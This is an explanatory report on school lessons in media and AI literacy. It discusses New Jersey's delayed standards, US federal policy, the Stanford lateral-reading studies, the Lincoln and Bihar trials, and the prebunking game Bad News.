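The standards are also late. In September 2025 the New Jersey State Board of Education (2025) expected to adopt them in spring 2026. In June 2026 it approved revised science standards but left the draft that contains information literacy open for comment until 31 July, according to the New Jersey School Boards Association (2026). The State Board's *Wednesday, September 9, 2026 Agenda* (2026) still listed no vote on the draft. The New Jersey Department of Education anticipated in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in February 2026, that teaching would begin in September 2027.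 By then, a pupil who was in grade 8 when the governor signed the law in January 2023 will have left school.

### How many states have acted

Thirty-seven states had published official guidance on AI in schools by August 2026, according to the Associated Press report *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026). Fewer states may require AI literacy, because guidance can cover cheating, privacy and which tools to buy without asking schools to teach pupils anything. A legal duty may not require such teaching either. Utah's districts must have AI policies by July 2027, but a district could meet that requirement by setting rules only on homework.

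For media literacy, the campaign group Media Literacy Now counted just under 20 states with some kind of law by early 2024. Its total includes states like California, where officials only have to consider the subject. Illinois has gone further and required every public high school to teach a unit on media literacy since 2022, though the unit can be short. The number of states where pupils must have lessons on either subject is therefore well below the headline totals.

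### Federal support for AI skills but not misinformation research

In April 2025 the federal government cut support for misinformation research while promoting AI education. On 18 April the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, announced that it was ending grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants on misinformation and disinformation. On 23 April President Trump signed the executive order "Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth".

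The order set up a White House task force on AI education and a national student competition, the Presidential AI Challenge. It directed the task force to find partners, including AI companies, to produce online resources that teach "foundational AI literacy and critical thinking skills". It also directed the education secretary to give priority to AI in teacher-training grants. The order doesn't list what pupils should learn at each age, and schools don't have to follow it. Its stated aims are to prepare young people for work with AI and to keep the United States ahead in the technology, and it doesn't mention misinformation or bias.

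The administration withdrew from misinformation research on free speech grounds. On his first day back, in January 2025, Trump signed an order accusing the previous government of using the fight against misinformation as a cover for censorship, mainly by pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court had dismissed a case about that pressure in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown they had the right to sue, so it never decided whether the pressure was unlawful. NSF applied the same reasoning to research, saying it would not support work against misinformation that officials could use to restrict Americans' speech "in a manner that advances a preferred narrative".

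Researchers reply that studying how people judge a claim is different from deleting it. This is a good answer for teaching, because a pupil who learns to check a post can still read, believe and share it. Critics of the grants did not always make this distinction. In a 2024 report on NSF funding, Republican staff of a House committee attacked both software for flagging false posts and a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that aimed to teach groups such as older adults and veterans to judge information online.

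Supporters of the state laws base their case on citizenship rather than jobs. Jorden Schiff, an assistant education commissioner in New Jersey, told the state board that future leaders need to be able to "identify fact from fiction", as NJ Spotlight News reported. The Fulcrum's *AI Literacy Is a Civic Skill, Not Just a Career Skill* (2026), an opinion article, complains that schools are teaching children to use AI for work and asks whether children are also learning to question it as citizens.

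The two subjects overlap too much for the federal government to separate them cleanly. In July 2025 the Education Department proposed a priority for its own grants that included teaching pupils to detect AI-generated misinformation. A district might therefore win federal money for a lesson on studies invented by chatbots, while a university could lose its grant for testing a lesson on studies invented by campaigners, even though pupils would check both kinds by looking for the study.

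The loss of research money affects states that never wanted a federal curriculum. New Jersey is about to require lessons for more than a million pupils, and someone should test whether they work. NSF was an obvious source of funding for such a test. The state or a private foundation could pay instead, but the legislature put no money into the lessons and may not want to pay for a trial.

### AI literacy in Charleston

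South Carolina had no state guidance on AI in August 2026, so the Charleston County School District, which has 50,000 pupils, wrote its own policy. Gecker and Bynum report that the district first held focus groups and found that pupils were using AI everywhere with little guidance. It also hired AI for Education, an organisation that trains schools.

At a training session before the new school year, the organisation's founder, Amanda Bickerstaff, asked an AI tool for a map of the world. The map labelled Mali as "Mail", Egypt as "Sopth" and Libya as "Africa". The teachers gasped and laughed, and Bickerstaff recommended the exercise for children who trust these tools too much.

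The demonstration is memorable, but it uses an unusually easy case. The teachers saw the mistakes because they already knew where Egypt was. A paragraph about an invented medical study has no spelling mistakes to give it away. Image generators are also improving quickly, so a teacher who repeats the exercise next year may get a correct map and leave the class more trusting than before.

Charleston's course for middle and high school pupils takes them through familiar situations, such as asking a chatbot for help with a research paper, and shows that the answer may include made-up studies. It also warns them not to share personal information with AI tools. Ray Knauer, who teaches a high school research class, plans to discuss examples of invented facts and AI bias. He doesn't want to scare pupils away from AI or encourage them to rush into using it.

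Utah has trained far more teachers. Over the past year its state AI specialist, Matt Winters, led sessions for more than 7,000, almost a third of the state's public school teachers. The training starts with how AI works, so that teachers understand bias, invented facts and privacy. A team of eight also travelled the state giving over 150 sessions, funded by a $500,000 grant from a local healthcare provider. At about $3,300 a session at most, basic training need not be expensive, but a poorer state may not find a donor. These figures show how many teachers attended but don't measure what their pupils learned.

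In both states, as in China's guide for schools, most of this teaching is about errors that AI systems make, and much less is about falsehoods that people spread. The Charleston course tells pupils to "always verify any factual information" they get from generative AI. That would be good advice for viral posts too, but it helps only if pupils know how to verify something. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure doesn't verify anything. If it has cited a study that doesn't exist, pupils have a good chance of discovering this by searching for the title and authors in a library database.

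## Lateral reading lessons in American schools

Few American teenagers check who is behind a website, even when they are online and the task calls for it. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Students’ Civic Online Reasoning*, set six live web tasks for 3,446 high school pupils whose backgrounds matched those of pupils nationally. Ninety per cent got no credit on four of the six tasks, according to *Students civic online reasoning*, a summary by the Stanford History Education Group, which led the study.

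One task used an anonymous Facebook video that supposedly showed people stuffing ballot boxes in the 2016 Democratic primaries, but the footage came from Russia. Fifty-two per cent of pupils called it strong evidence of voter fraud in the United States, and only three pupils found the original. Nearly everyone who doubted the video therefore did so without tracing its source. They were right, but pupils who rely on a hunch may also doubt genuine videos.

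In another task, pupils had to judge whether co2science.org was a reliable source on climate change. Fossil fuel companies fund the group that runs the site, as the News Literacy Project's *Study* explains. Ninety-six per cent of pupils did not find this out, and fewer than 2 per cent of answers reached the top level, "Mastery". Pupils judged the site by its appearance, its .org address, its "About" page and the amount of information on it.

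### How fact-checkers judge a website

Stanford's researchers based their lessons on an earlier study of experts. For *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants compared articles on bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has about 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, which has a few hundred and split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians wouldn't choose between them, and 60 per cent of the students chose the College.

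The fact-checkers did better because they left the page. Wineburg and McGrew called this lateral reading, after the row of browser tabs that the fact-checkers opened. Another task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argued that Danish-style wages would bring higher food prices and fewer jobs to the United States. One fact-checker investigated it like this:

1. She looked at the article for six seconds, then clicked on "About" and learned that the site was a project of the Employment Policies Institute.
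2. She opened the institute's own site in a new tab. It described itself as a non-profit research organisation, which she called "profoundly not helpful".
3. After about half a minute, she searched for the institute's name in another tab. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, which described the institute as a front group created by a public relations firm.
4. SourceWatch belongs to a left-leaning campaign group, so its word alone wasn't enough. She followed its citation to a National Public Radio story, in which a New York Times reporter described visiting the institute and seeing no evidence that it had an office.
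5. After a little over two minutes, she returned to the original article and concluded that the site was "advancing an agenda".

The firm, Berman and Company, lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Participants had five minutes to evaluate the site, and those who had not reached the institute's website by then got a prompt and up to three more minutes.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
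| Average score before the prompt (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Share who identified the firm or its owner | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The fact-checker had found a reason to expect bias in the source, because an industry that pays low wages was funding the argument against raising them. To find out whether the argument was wrong, she would have needed to look at research on wages and prices. Lateral reading is mainly a quick way to decide how far to trust a page and whether it is worth reading closely.

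Lateral reading also depends on other skills. One historian searched for the site by typing "minimum wage.com", with a space and no other words. She got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating, and gave up. The fact-checkers knew how to phrase a search and which news outlets had good reputations. They also practised what Wineburg and McGrew call click restraint, reading through the search results before choosing one. When asked who had paid for a lawsuit, the students found the name faster than the fact-checkers but relied on worse sources.

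### Checklists and the sample lesson

Many schools and libraries teach pupils to judge a website with a checklist. A common one is the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose). Pupils often answer its questions by looking at the page itself. Judged that way, minimumwage.com would do well because it had a professional design, links to the New York Times and a tab for research reports. Anyone who wants to mislead people can supply all of these.

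Wineburg and McGrew argue that checklists may even make pupils easier to fool. This is plausible, but they did not compare people who used a checklist with people who didn't. A checklist question about authority could also prompt a pupil to search for the publisher elsewhere, and the important difference is whether she leaves the page to find the answer.

In a sample lesson from the Stanford programme, the teacher judges two sources without leaving the page, and groups of pupils then investigate them laterally. The first is the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has a .com address, simple language and prominent requests for donations. Pupils discover that the foundation is a well-respected charity. The second is a post by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. Pupils discover that he sells supplements and that the American medicines regulator has warned him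 about illegal health claims. The lesson sensibly pairs a good source that looks doubtful with a bad one that looks impressive, because pupils who see only bad sources may learn to distrust everything.

### The trial in Lincoln, Nebraska

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of the lessons in an urban school district, which Wineburg later named in Education Week (2023) as Lincoln, Nebraska. The trial took place in spring 2019 in a compulsory government course at the district's six high schools. Most pupils were in their last year. The taught group had 271 pupils, and the comparison group, which had its usual government lessons, had 228.

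*A 'Good News' Story* (Sawchuk, 2020) reports that the researchers paired schools with similar pupils and chose at random which half would use the new materials. The pupils' regular teachers received training, then taught six 50-minute lessons over three months. After a pilot with 441 pupils on the West Coast, the researchers had decided to teach fewer strategies and spend more time on lateral reading.

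Pupils took a seven-task test before the lessons and a parallel version afterwards, with the same questions but different web content. For example, they first judged an unknown person's photo that supposedly showed the effects of the Syrian war, and later one that supposedly showed flowers damaged by the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Scorers agreed closely on the marks.

The taught pupils gained about 2.5 points on a 14-point scale and the comparison group just over half a point, according to Sawchuk's report on an early version of the study. Edutopia's *What Fact-Checkers Know About Media Literacy—and Students Should, Too* (2022) puts the final gains at 71 per cent and 25 per cent. If the final point gains were close to the early ones, the taught pupils rose from about 3.5 points to about 6. Stanford's own announcement, *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews,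 2022), describes this as doing twice as well, which is generous. It adds that the pupils still earned only half the possible points.

This is a good result for five hours of teaching, but the test covered more than lateral reading. The researchers list lateral reading among the skills assessed in only one task, which is about a climate website. Other tasks cover sponsored articles, anonymous comments and when to trust Wikipedia. Four of the seven tasks are about a single source that pupils should doubt, and only one is about a single source they should trust, a locked Wikipedia page. Pupils also had to give good reasons, but those who had become more suspicious of everything might still have gained some marks, so the total score does not measure discernment.

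Another weakness is that there were only six schools. If the researchers had tossed a coin within each of three pairs to decide which school taught the lessons, the taught school would come out ahead in all three pairs one time in eight even if the lessons did nothing. A gap of about two points makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a trial in 20 more schools would be much more convincing than one with more pupils in the same six.

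Sawchuk also reports preliminary evidence that Black pupils and those who didn't speak English at home improved less than their classmates. A district could therefore raise its average score while widening the gap between groups. The same people designed the lessons and the test and ran the trial, which Google's charitable arm paid for. Google has an interest in a remedy that teaches people to search better without requiring changes to its search engine.

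### Later studies in the United States and Canada

The largest later study with school pupils comes from Canada. In *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues studied 2,278 middle and high school pupils who took a course called CTRL-F. They compared 316 of these pupils with a group of 287, matched by teacher, and found that the taught pupils used lateral reading more afterwards. CIVIX, which runs the course, reports on its page *The Evidence* that pupils read laterally 11 per cent of the time before the course and 59 per cent a week after it.

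McGrew and Breakstone (2022), in *Civic Online Reasoning Across the Curriculum*, tested lessons that biology and geography teachers gave to 574 pupils aged about 14 or 15. The pupils did significantly better on a test after the lessons than on one before, which gives some support to Finland's approach of teaching media literacy in every subject. But part of the gain might have happened without the lessons, since the comparison group in Lincoln improved by about a fifth as much as the taught group.

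*Measuring what matters* looks more closely at the answers of 109 pupils taught by one of these biology teachers. The share who tried to read laterally about a climate website rose from 7 per cent to 61 per cent after five lessons. Some pupils left the page, found that large companies such as Exxon Mobil funded the site, and wrongly concluded that this made it credible. They had learned the procedure, but they also needed to know why an oil company might want to influence what people believe about the climate.

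Younger pupils can learn some of this too. The Digital Inquiry Group's *Middle School Students Are Smarter Online Readers* describes a study in which pupils became more likely to open a new tab and search for an unfamiliar site, though they also kept using their old methods. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, a Swedish study from 2025, notes that checking information this way may be especially hard for students who think they are already good at it.

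Few of these studies followed pupils for long. In Canada, 994 pupils, fewer than half of those who took the course, took another test six weeks after it and had kept their gains. Six weeks is short compared with the years they will need the skill.

### Whether pupils do it without being asked

All these tests asked pupils to evaluate something, and the climate task in *Measuring what matters* even told them they could use any online resource, including new searches. The rise to 61 per cent on that task shows that many had learned what to do when a teacher asks, but it doesn't show whether they do the same on their phones in their own time.

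Asking pupils about their habits won't settle whether they read laterally. In *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, American college students rated how often they checked information for school work against another source, and before any lessons they averaged about 3.8 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). The Canadian pupils also said before their course that they preferred some lateral reading strategies, but they rarely used them.

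The anecdotal evidence is mixed. CIVIX quotes a teacher whose pupils had debunked claims from TikTok and YouTube on their own, although an organisation promoting its course would naturally choose an encouraging example. In a classroom exchange in SERC's *After lateral reading*, a pupil reads about fines for vaping and says this doesn't happen at their school. When a classmate suggests research, the pupil replies, "Nah not research. It's not true."

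Pupils also can't check everything they see. The fact-checker took about two minutes over minimumwage.com, and at that speed a pupil who scrolls past 200 posts in an evening would need more than six hours to check them all. She has to choose the few that matter, such as a health claim she might act on or a story she is about to forward. The Stanford lessons teach pupils to ignore low-quality sites, but a better test would measure how well they choose what to check. For example, a history teacher could include a dubious website in an ordinary assignment two months after the lessons, and researchers could record which pupils look it up.

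### When a search returns an AI-written summary

The Lincoln and Canadian pupils learned to search when Google mostly returned a list of links. In May 2024 Google began putting AI-written summaries above the results for users in the United States. This changes the third step of the fact-checker's search, in which she passed over four results and picked a fifth. The software has already chosen the sources and merged them into a paragraph, so a pupil has less reason to practise click restraint.

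This will sometimes help her. If the summary begins with the fact that a public relations firm created the institute, she learns in seconds what 60 per cent of the Stanford students never found. But if the software draws on results like the historian's, which all came from the organisation under investigation, the summary might describe the institute as "a non-profit research organisation that studies employment policy". This is how the institute describes itself, but because the summary repeats it in a neutral voice, the pupil might take it for an independent view.

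There is little direct evidence on how AI summaries affect checking. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Frommholz, 2026) compared a social science search engine with and without them. The 30 participants clicked on slightly fewer results when summaries were available. The study was small and did not involve pupils checking a suspicious website, but even a small fall in clicks matters for lateral reading, which consists of opening other pages.

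Relying on AI to check information may also weaken people's own ability to check it. *Althea* (2026) cites a month-long study in which participants discussed news items with an AI system. Their accuracy improved immediately, but four weeks later their unaided accuracy had fallen, mainly on fake items. Only 67 of the 105 people recruited completed the study, and a conversation with a chatbot is different from a search summary, so the result is only tentative evidence of this risk.

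Lateral reading still works if pupils treat the summary as a starting point. They can open the pages it cites, check that they support it, and find out who runs them. They can also add words such as "funding" to the search, which the historian failed to do. In *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, Laflen (2026) disputes the claim in the title but recommends lateral reading for AI-written texts too.

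Teachers may need to give more specific instructions than "fact-check AI". *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) suggests asking whether an AI system's answer is accurate, complete enough, relevant to the task and suited to its audience. For the Employment Policies Institute, the question about completeness would be the most useful, because every word of the summary could be true and a pupil would still need to find out who pays for the research.

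## Bihar, India: a randomised trial of classroom lessons on misinformation

A trial in Bihar, India's poorest state, was far larger than the one in Lincoln. In *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) studied 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. They randomly assigned each village to lessons on misinformation or lessons in spoken English. Pupils who took the misinformation lessons became better at telling true health claims from false ones, and most of the gain remained about four months later.

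Only 11.5 per cent of these pupils owned a phone and 19 per cent used the internet, so they relied mostly on their families for information. In the comparison group, 55 per cent believed the false claim that exorcism can cure snake bites, which is dangerous because someone who acts on it may reach a hospital too late.

### What the pupils learned

Jeevika, an agency of the Bihar government, promoted the course as an official one with a certificate. Classes met after school in 100 community libraries between November 2023 and March 2024. There were four 90-minute sessions, two or three weeks apart, so a pupil who attended them all had six hours of teaching:

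1. What misinformation is, where it appears and what harm it does, with local examples such as doctored pictures on WhatsApp.
2. Confirmation bias, bias in the news media, and critical thinking.
3. How to judge a source, verify a claim and decide whether to share it. This included reverse image search, WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label and Indian fact-checking websites.
4. Vaccines, and how to talk to relatives who spread false claims.

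In one exercise in the last session, a pupil played a parent who repeats a false health claim at dinner, and another played the child who has to respond. Responding is difficult where children are expected to defer to their elders. Pupils also had homework between sessions and took home summary sheets.

The teachers taught pupils to notice emotional language, to avoid trusting a claim just because it came from someone in their own community, and to ask who is qualified to judge it. For a health claim, that might be the local government health worker. The teachers did not recommend particular newspapers or channels. Nearly all the examples were about health, and none of the sessions covered algorithmic bias.

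### Why the design is unusually strong

Jeevika's staff asked families near each library whether their child would like to join a free government course, without telling them the subject. The researchers surveyed the pupils before randomly assigning 294 villages to misinformation classes and 289 to English classes. If families had chosen the subject, the misinformation classes might have attracted pupils who were already more sceptical.

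The English lessons also had role-play and group exercises. A comparison group with no course would not have had the trips to the library, the new friends or the attention from officials, any of which might have affected its answers. Giving the comparison group English lessons let the researchers largely rule out these influences.

The trial covered 583 villages, so a few unusual ones make little difference to the result, whereas one unusually good school can change the result of a study with only six schools, like the one in Lincoln. The researchers also published their planned measures before the first survey after the course, which left them less free to pick flattering results later.

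Pupils attended an average of 2.97 of the four sessions, and 53 per cent attended all of them. The main results count everyone assigned to a course, even those who never came, because comparing only the keenest pupils would have undone the benefit of random assignment. Interviewers reached 12,008 of the original pupils in the weeks after the course, and the share they did not reach was similar in both groups.

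The groups had different kinds of teachers, however. DataLEADS, a media-literacy organisation in Delhi, chose 50 people, including journalists, professors and fact-checkers, from 400 applicants to teach about misinformation. A local consultant recruited the English teachers. The trial therefore measures the effect of these lessons with these teachers, and weaker teachers might have achieved less.

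Amar and colleagues describe their trial as the first to test a sustained course of this kind by random assignment. They overlook Lincoln, where pupils had six lessons over three months. But the Bihar trial gives much firmer evidence, and it followed some pupils for longer.

### Results just after the course

The table gives each effect in standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

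| Outcome | When | Effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment, health claims | Weeks after | 0.32 | 0.27 to 0.37 |
| Sharing true claims rather than false ones | Weeks after | 0.21 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Trusting reliable sources over unreliable ones | Weeks after | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Health beliefs and preferences | Weeks after | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Attitudes to checking and correcting | Weeks after | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
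| Willingness to act against misinformation | Weeks after | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Awareness of misinformation and bias | Weeks after | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Discernment, health claims | About 4 months | 0.26 | 0.17 to 0.35 |
| Discernment, political claims | About 4 months | 0.31 | 0.21 to 0.41 |
| Trusting reliable sources over unreliable ones | About 4 months | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| Parents' discernment, health claims | About 4 months | 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.38 |

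Interviewers measured discernment by asking pupils to rate four true claims (such as that smoking causes lung cancer) and four false ones (such as that papaya leaves cure dengue) on a four-point scale. Almost all the gain came from the false claims, which pupils who took the course rejected more strongly by 0.50 standard deviations. Their belief in the true claims fell by 0.08 standard deviations. The course therefore worked much like lesson A in the worked example, which reduced belief in false items only, but it also caused a little of the general distrust seen in lesson B.

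Amar and colleagues consider the extra distrust acceptable because these pupils tended to believe almost everything and well-known Indian news outlets also spread falsehoods. During the 2025 conflict with Pakistan, some channels showed video-game footage as real combat. Their argument is fair, but the true claims in the test were too easy to show how much distrust the course caused. Nearly every pupil already believed that handwashing prevents infection. A course that made pupils doubt less familiar truths, such as a warning about a new drug, might look harmless on this test.

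Teachers had discussed only two of the eight claims in class. Without those two, the effect was still 0.27, so pupils were doing more than remembering answers. But they may just have learned to reject all traditional or folk cures. Three of the four false claims were about such cures, so a pupil who did this would do well without checking anything. The course had its smallest effect, 0.18, on the fourth false claim, that mobile phone towers cause cancer.

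Pupils who took the lessons became less willing to share false claims but stayed just as willing to share true ones. They also became more suspicious of WhatsApp forwards and family remedies, while their trust in reliable sources hardly changed.

Pupils who took the lessons said they were less inclined to use home remedies or visit traditional healers for a serious illness, and slightly more confident that vaccines are safe. These answers are weaker evidence than the discernment scores, because after four sessions pupils knew what their teachers wanted them to say. The researchers wanted to know whether more pupils got vaccinated, but they could not easily obtain the records.

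The researchers made pupils two offers to test whether they would act on what they had learned. Pupils could enter a lottery for a subscription to a serious newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and they could volunteer as "truth ambassadors" who dispel rumours in a crisis. The course had no overall effect on these choices. Most pupils in both groups picked the newspaper and volunteered, so there was little room for improvement.

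Amar and colleagues report that boys became more willing to act and girls did not, and suggest that local expectations discourage girls from speaking up. The difference between boys and girls is clear for attitudes, but the difference on the two offers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Overall, pupils who took the lessons said they would avoid sharing a friend's false claim, but they were no more willing to correct the friend.

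Although the second session was about bias, pupils taught about misinformation did no better than the English group on questions about confirmation bias, and they scored 0.14 standard deviations lower on questions about how news can be manipulated. They may have forgotten the session, which took place at least two months earlier, and the questions tested concepts more than skills. Even so, pupils can evidently get better at rejecting false claims without understanding source bias any better.

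### Political claims and parents four months later

About four months after the course, interviewers telephoned a random selection of families. They reached 2,059 of the 4,933 pupils they tried, at similar rates in both groups, and also interviewed a parent or guardian of each. The effect on health discernment was 0.26, not clearly different from the earlier 0.32, and the researchers could no longer detect a fall in belief in true claims. The effect on trust in sources had roughly halved.

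The interviewers also asked about political stories that had gone viral during India's 2024 general election. Teachers had kept politics out of the lessons because the course was a partnership with the government. Pupils who had taken the course were still better at telling true stories from false ones, by 0.31. A rule about folk cures can't explain this result, so the pupils had probably learned something more general about judging claims.

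Parents of taught pupils did better on health claims by 0.27, about as much as the pupils did, although they had not taken the course. Amar and colleagues suggest that pupils passed on what they learned through conversation, homework and the summary sheets. If so, the course reached twice as many people for the same money.

The effect on parents is surprisingly large. If they learned as much at home as their children did in the library, the sheets and conversations may produce much of the programme's benefit, and a cheaper programme could send home the sheets alone. Some parents may also have overheard their child's answers before giving their own, since many families share a phone. The improvement was clear only for health claims, and the interval is wide enough that the true effect on parents could be well below the effect on pupils.

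### The earlier trial with adults

One of the researchers, Sumitra Badrinathan, had already tried to teach adults in Bihar to recognise misinformation, with a disappointing result. *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2020) describes a trial in the city of Gaya during the 2019 general election. Survey workers visited people at home and showed them how to do a reverse image search and use the fact-checking site Alt News. They then corrected four false political stories and left a leaflet of tips. The comparison group heard about plastic pollution instead.

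| | Adults in Gaya, 2019 | Pupils across Bihar, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,224 adults with their own phone, internet and WhatsApp | 13,592 pupils, few with their own phone |
| Teaching | One home visit of up to an hour | Four 90-minute group sessions |
| Who taught | A survey worker | A teacher on a government-backed course |
| Topic | Political rumours | Health |
| Test items | 12 false, 2 true | 4 false, 4 true |
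| Average effect | None detected | 0.32 |

Immediately after the visit, fewer than 5 per cent of participants believed either of two stories that the survey worker had just corrected. Two weeks later, the taught group was no better than the comparison group at identifying false stories.

The average combines opposite effects on two political groups. Among people who did not support the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's ruling party, the training raised the number of false pro-BJP stories they identified by 0.28. Among BJP supporters, it lowered that number by 0.14. Badrinathan attributes this to motivated reasoning, or judging a claim by whether it suits one's own side. She suggests that the election strengthened party loyalties and that visits from campaigners made the study's own visits less memorable.

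The test also left little room for improvement, because participants rejected an average of 9.9 of the 12 false stories. In the later trial, by contrast, many pupils believed the false health claims. A course can look more effective simply because its pupils start with more mistaken beliefs.

The two trials differed in so many ways besides repetition that comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Teenagers may be less attached to a party than adults. Pupils may take a government course more seriously than a stranger at the door. A claim about dengue is also less likely to conflict with someone's political loyalties than one about the prime minister.

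### Whether lessons need repeating

Amar and colleagues favour repeated lessons. These should help because pupils can try a method at home, come back with questions and hear the main points again before they forget them. In the trial, pupils who attended only one session showed no clear benefit, while those who attended two were better at discernment. Changes in health preferences appeared only among pupils who attended at least three.

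But pupils decided how many sessions to attend. Those who came to all four were probably keener than those who stopped after one, and might have learned more even from a single session. A fair test would randomly assign some villages to one session and others to four, but the researchers could not afford this.

Their paper also overstates how poorly short lessons had worked before. It says that no earlier media-literacy intervention in the Global South had any effect, but a footnote reports that brief interventions improved discernment by 0.11 in India and by 0.12 to 0.15 in Côte d'Ivoire. In Pakistan, Ali and Qazi (2021), in *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, found that teaching worked better and its effects lasted longer with personalised feedback. Part of the benefit of classroom lessons may therefore come from teachers responding to pupils'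 mistakes, which they can do in a single session.

A newer trial in India shows that one short session can change beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested a 12-minute AI-generated video with 434 women who had little education. The presenter looked either like a woman from their own community or like a Westerner. Compared with women who saw no video, those who saw the local-looking presenter rejected false beliefs more firmly by 0.80 standard deviations, and those who saw the Western-looking one by 0.52. Both groups kept their gains for at least three weeks.

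The video corrected ten beliefs, such as that vaccines cause infertility, and the researchers measured belief in that kind of claim. It was not meant to teach a method for judging unfamiliar claims about politics, whereas the Bihar pupils could judge such claims months later. A ministry that needs to stop one dangerous rumour could use a video like this, but the Bihar trial provides better evidence on teaching a general skill.

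Before the Bihar results were available, Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024) recommended cheap, light-touch interventions just before events such as elections, in *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation*. This still makes sense for people who already know how to spot misinformation and need a reminder to do it, although Badrinathan's home visits just before people voted did not help on average.

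### How far the results apply elsewhere

The trial provides little evidence about AI-generated content. Pupils rated short statements in the surveys and were not tested on recognising deepfakes. The course covered reverse image search, but a newly generated picture may have no earlier copy to find. The advice to ask a qualified person would still help with a fake video of a doctor recommending cow urine, because pupils could follow it without recognising that the video was fake.

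The researchers found no sign that the course worked differently for BJP households, which is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Their agreement with the government barred them from asking families which party they supported, so they estimated it by asking local leaders how each sub-caste in the village usually voted. Such rough estimates could hide a real difference, and the comparison used the first survey, which was about health. The trial also can't show what would happen if a teacher told a class that a popular politician had lied.

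Government support both helped and limited the course. Over 95 per cent of the parents surveyed said they would enrol their child in such a course again, and more than a quarter of those gave trust in Jeevika as a reason. But the partnership also kept politics out of the lessons. John Marshall, a political scientist at Columbia University, says in Stanford Social Innovation Review that politicians who benefit from misinformation may not want schools to teach pupils to recognise it.

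The researchers deliberately kept the course out of ordinary schools to avoid poorly equipped classrooms, overworked teachers and high absence, although the magazine says it took place in "583 village schools". When surveyors visited Bihar's public schools in 2022, only about half of enrolled pupils were present. The trial's classes had proper seating, specially trained teachers, inspectors who made surprise visits, and local women who reminded families to come. The pupils had also volunteered and correctly answered a simple reading question.

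Amar and colleagues put the full cost at $4.84 per pupil. They estimate that it would fall below $1 if existing public school teachers gave the lessons and the government did not have to pay again for start-up work such as writing the curriculum. The trial did not test this cheaper version, and the researchers doubt that ordinary schools would get the same results without similar support. *Can Media Literacy Help Battle Misinformation*, an article in The Wire by one of the team, lists poor teacher training among the main barriers to such programmes, along with a lack of dedicated funding and of a coordinated policy.

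The researchers are more optimistic about richer countries with engaging schools and trusted institutions, where they see no reason the course wouldn't work. But pupils in Finland or England are much less likely to believe that exorcism cures snake bites, so they have less to gain from the same lessons. A course there would need claims that are harder to judge, and its effect could be smaller.

The trial won the best paper award of the American Political Science Association's experimental research section, according to American University's *Sumitra Badrinathan, Countering Misinformation Early* (2025). Marshall said that school training had "the greatest potential I've seen to combat misinformation". Badrinathan told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the next study would compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools.

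## Prebunking games and the pooled evidence on media-literacy teaching

A prebunking game takes about fifteen minutes, compared with six hours for the Bihar course, and needs little more than a browser, which makes it attractive to schools. The best known is Bad News, which the psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden developed at Cambridge with a Dutch media group. People who play it usually believe fewer false posts afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether players have become better judges of news or just more suspicious of everything.

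### How prebunking works

Prebunking comes from inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. He proposed that people who have met weak arguments against something they believe will resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus. The designers of newer games apply this idea to manipulation techniques rather than single beliefs, hoping that one lesson will protect people against many falsehoods.

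A prebunking lesson combines a warning, a weakened example and practice. For example, a teacher might warn pupils that advertisers sometimes use fake experts. She might then show them an invented advertisement in which a man in a white coat recommends chocolate for a broken leg, and explain the trick. Pupils would then look for fake experts in more realistic posts.

In Bad News, the player practises by spreading disinformation. The aim is to gain followers without losing credibility. The first round is about impersonation and goes roughly like this:

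1. The player posts an angry message under her own name and attracts very few followers.
2. She then poses as a well-known person or organisation, such as NASA, using an account name that differs slightly from the real one. She announces an invented emergency, such as an approaching meteor.
3. Fictional users panic and her follower count rises. A message on the screen points out the altered name, which the users missed.
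4. She sets up a professional-looking news site, chooses its name and earns a badge for impersonation.

The other five rounds cover emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting critics and trolling. The University of Cambridge research group's page *Bad News Game* describes these examples as "severely weakened doses" of the techniques. Thomas Nygren, a Swedish education professor who has tested the game in schools, thinks this kind of teaching matters more now that people can rarely recognise a deepfake by eye.

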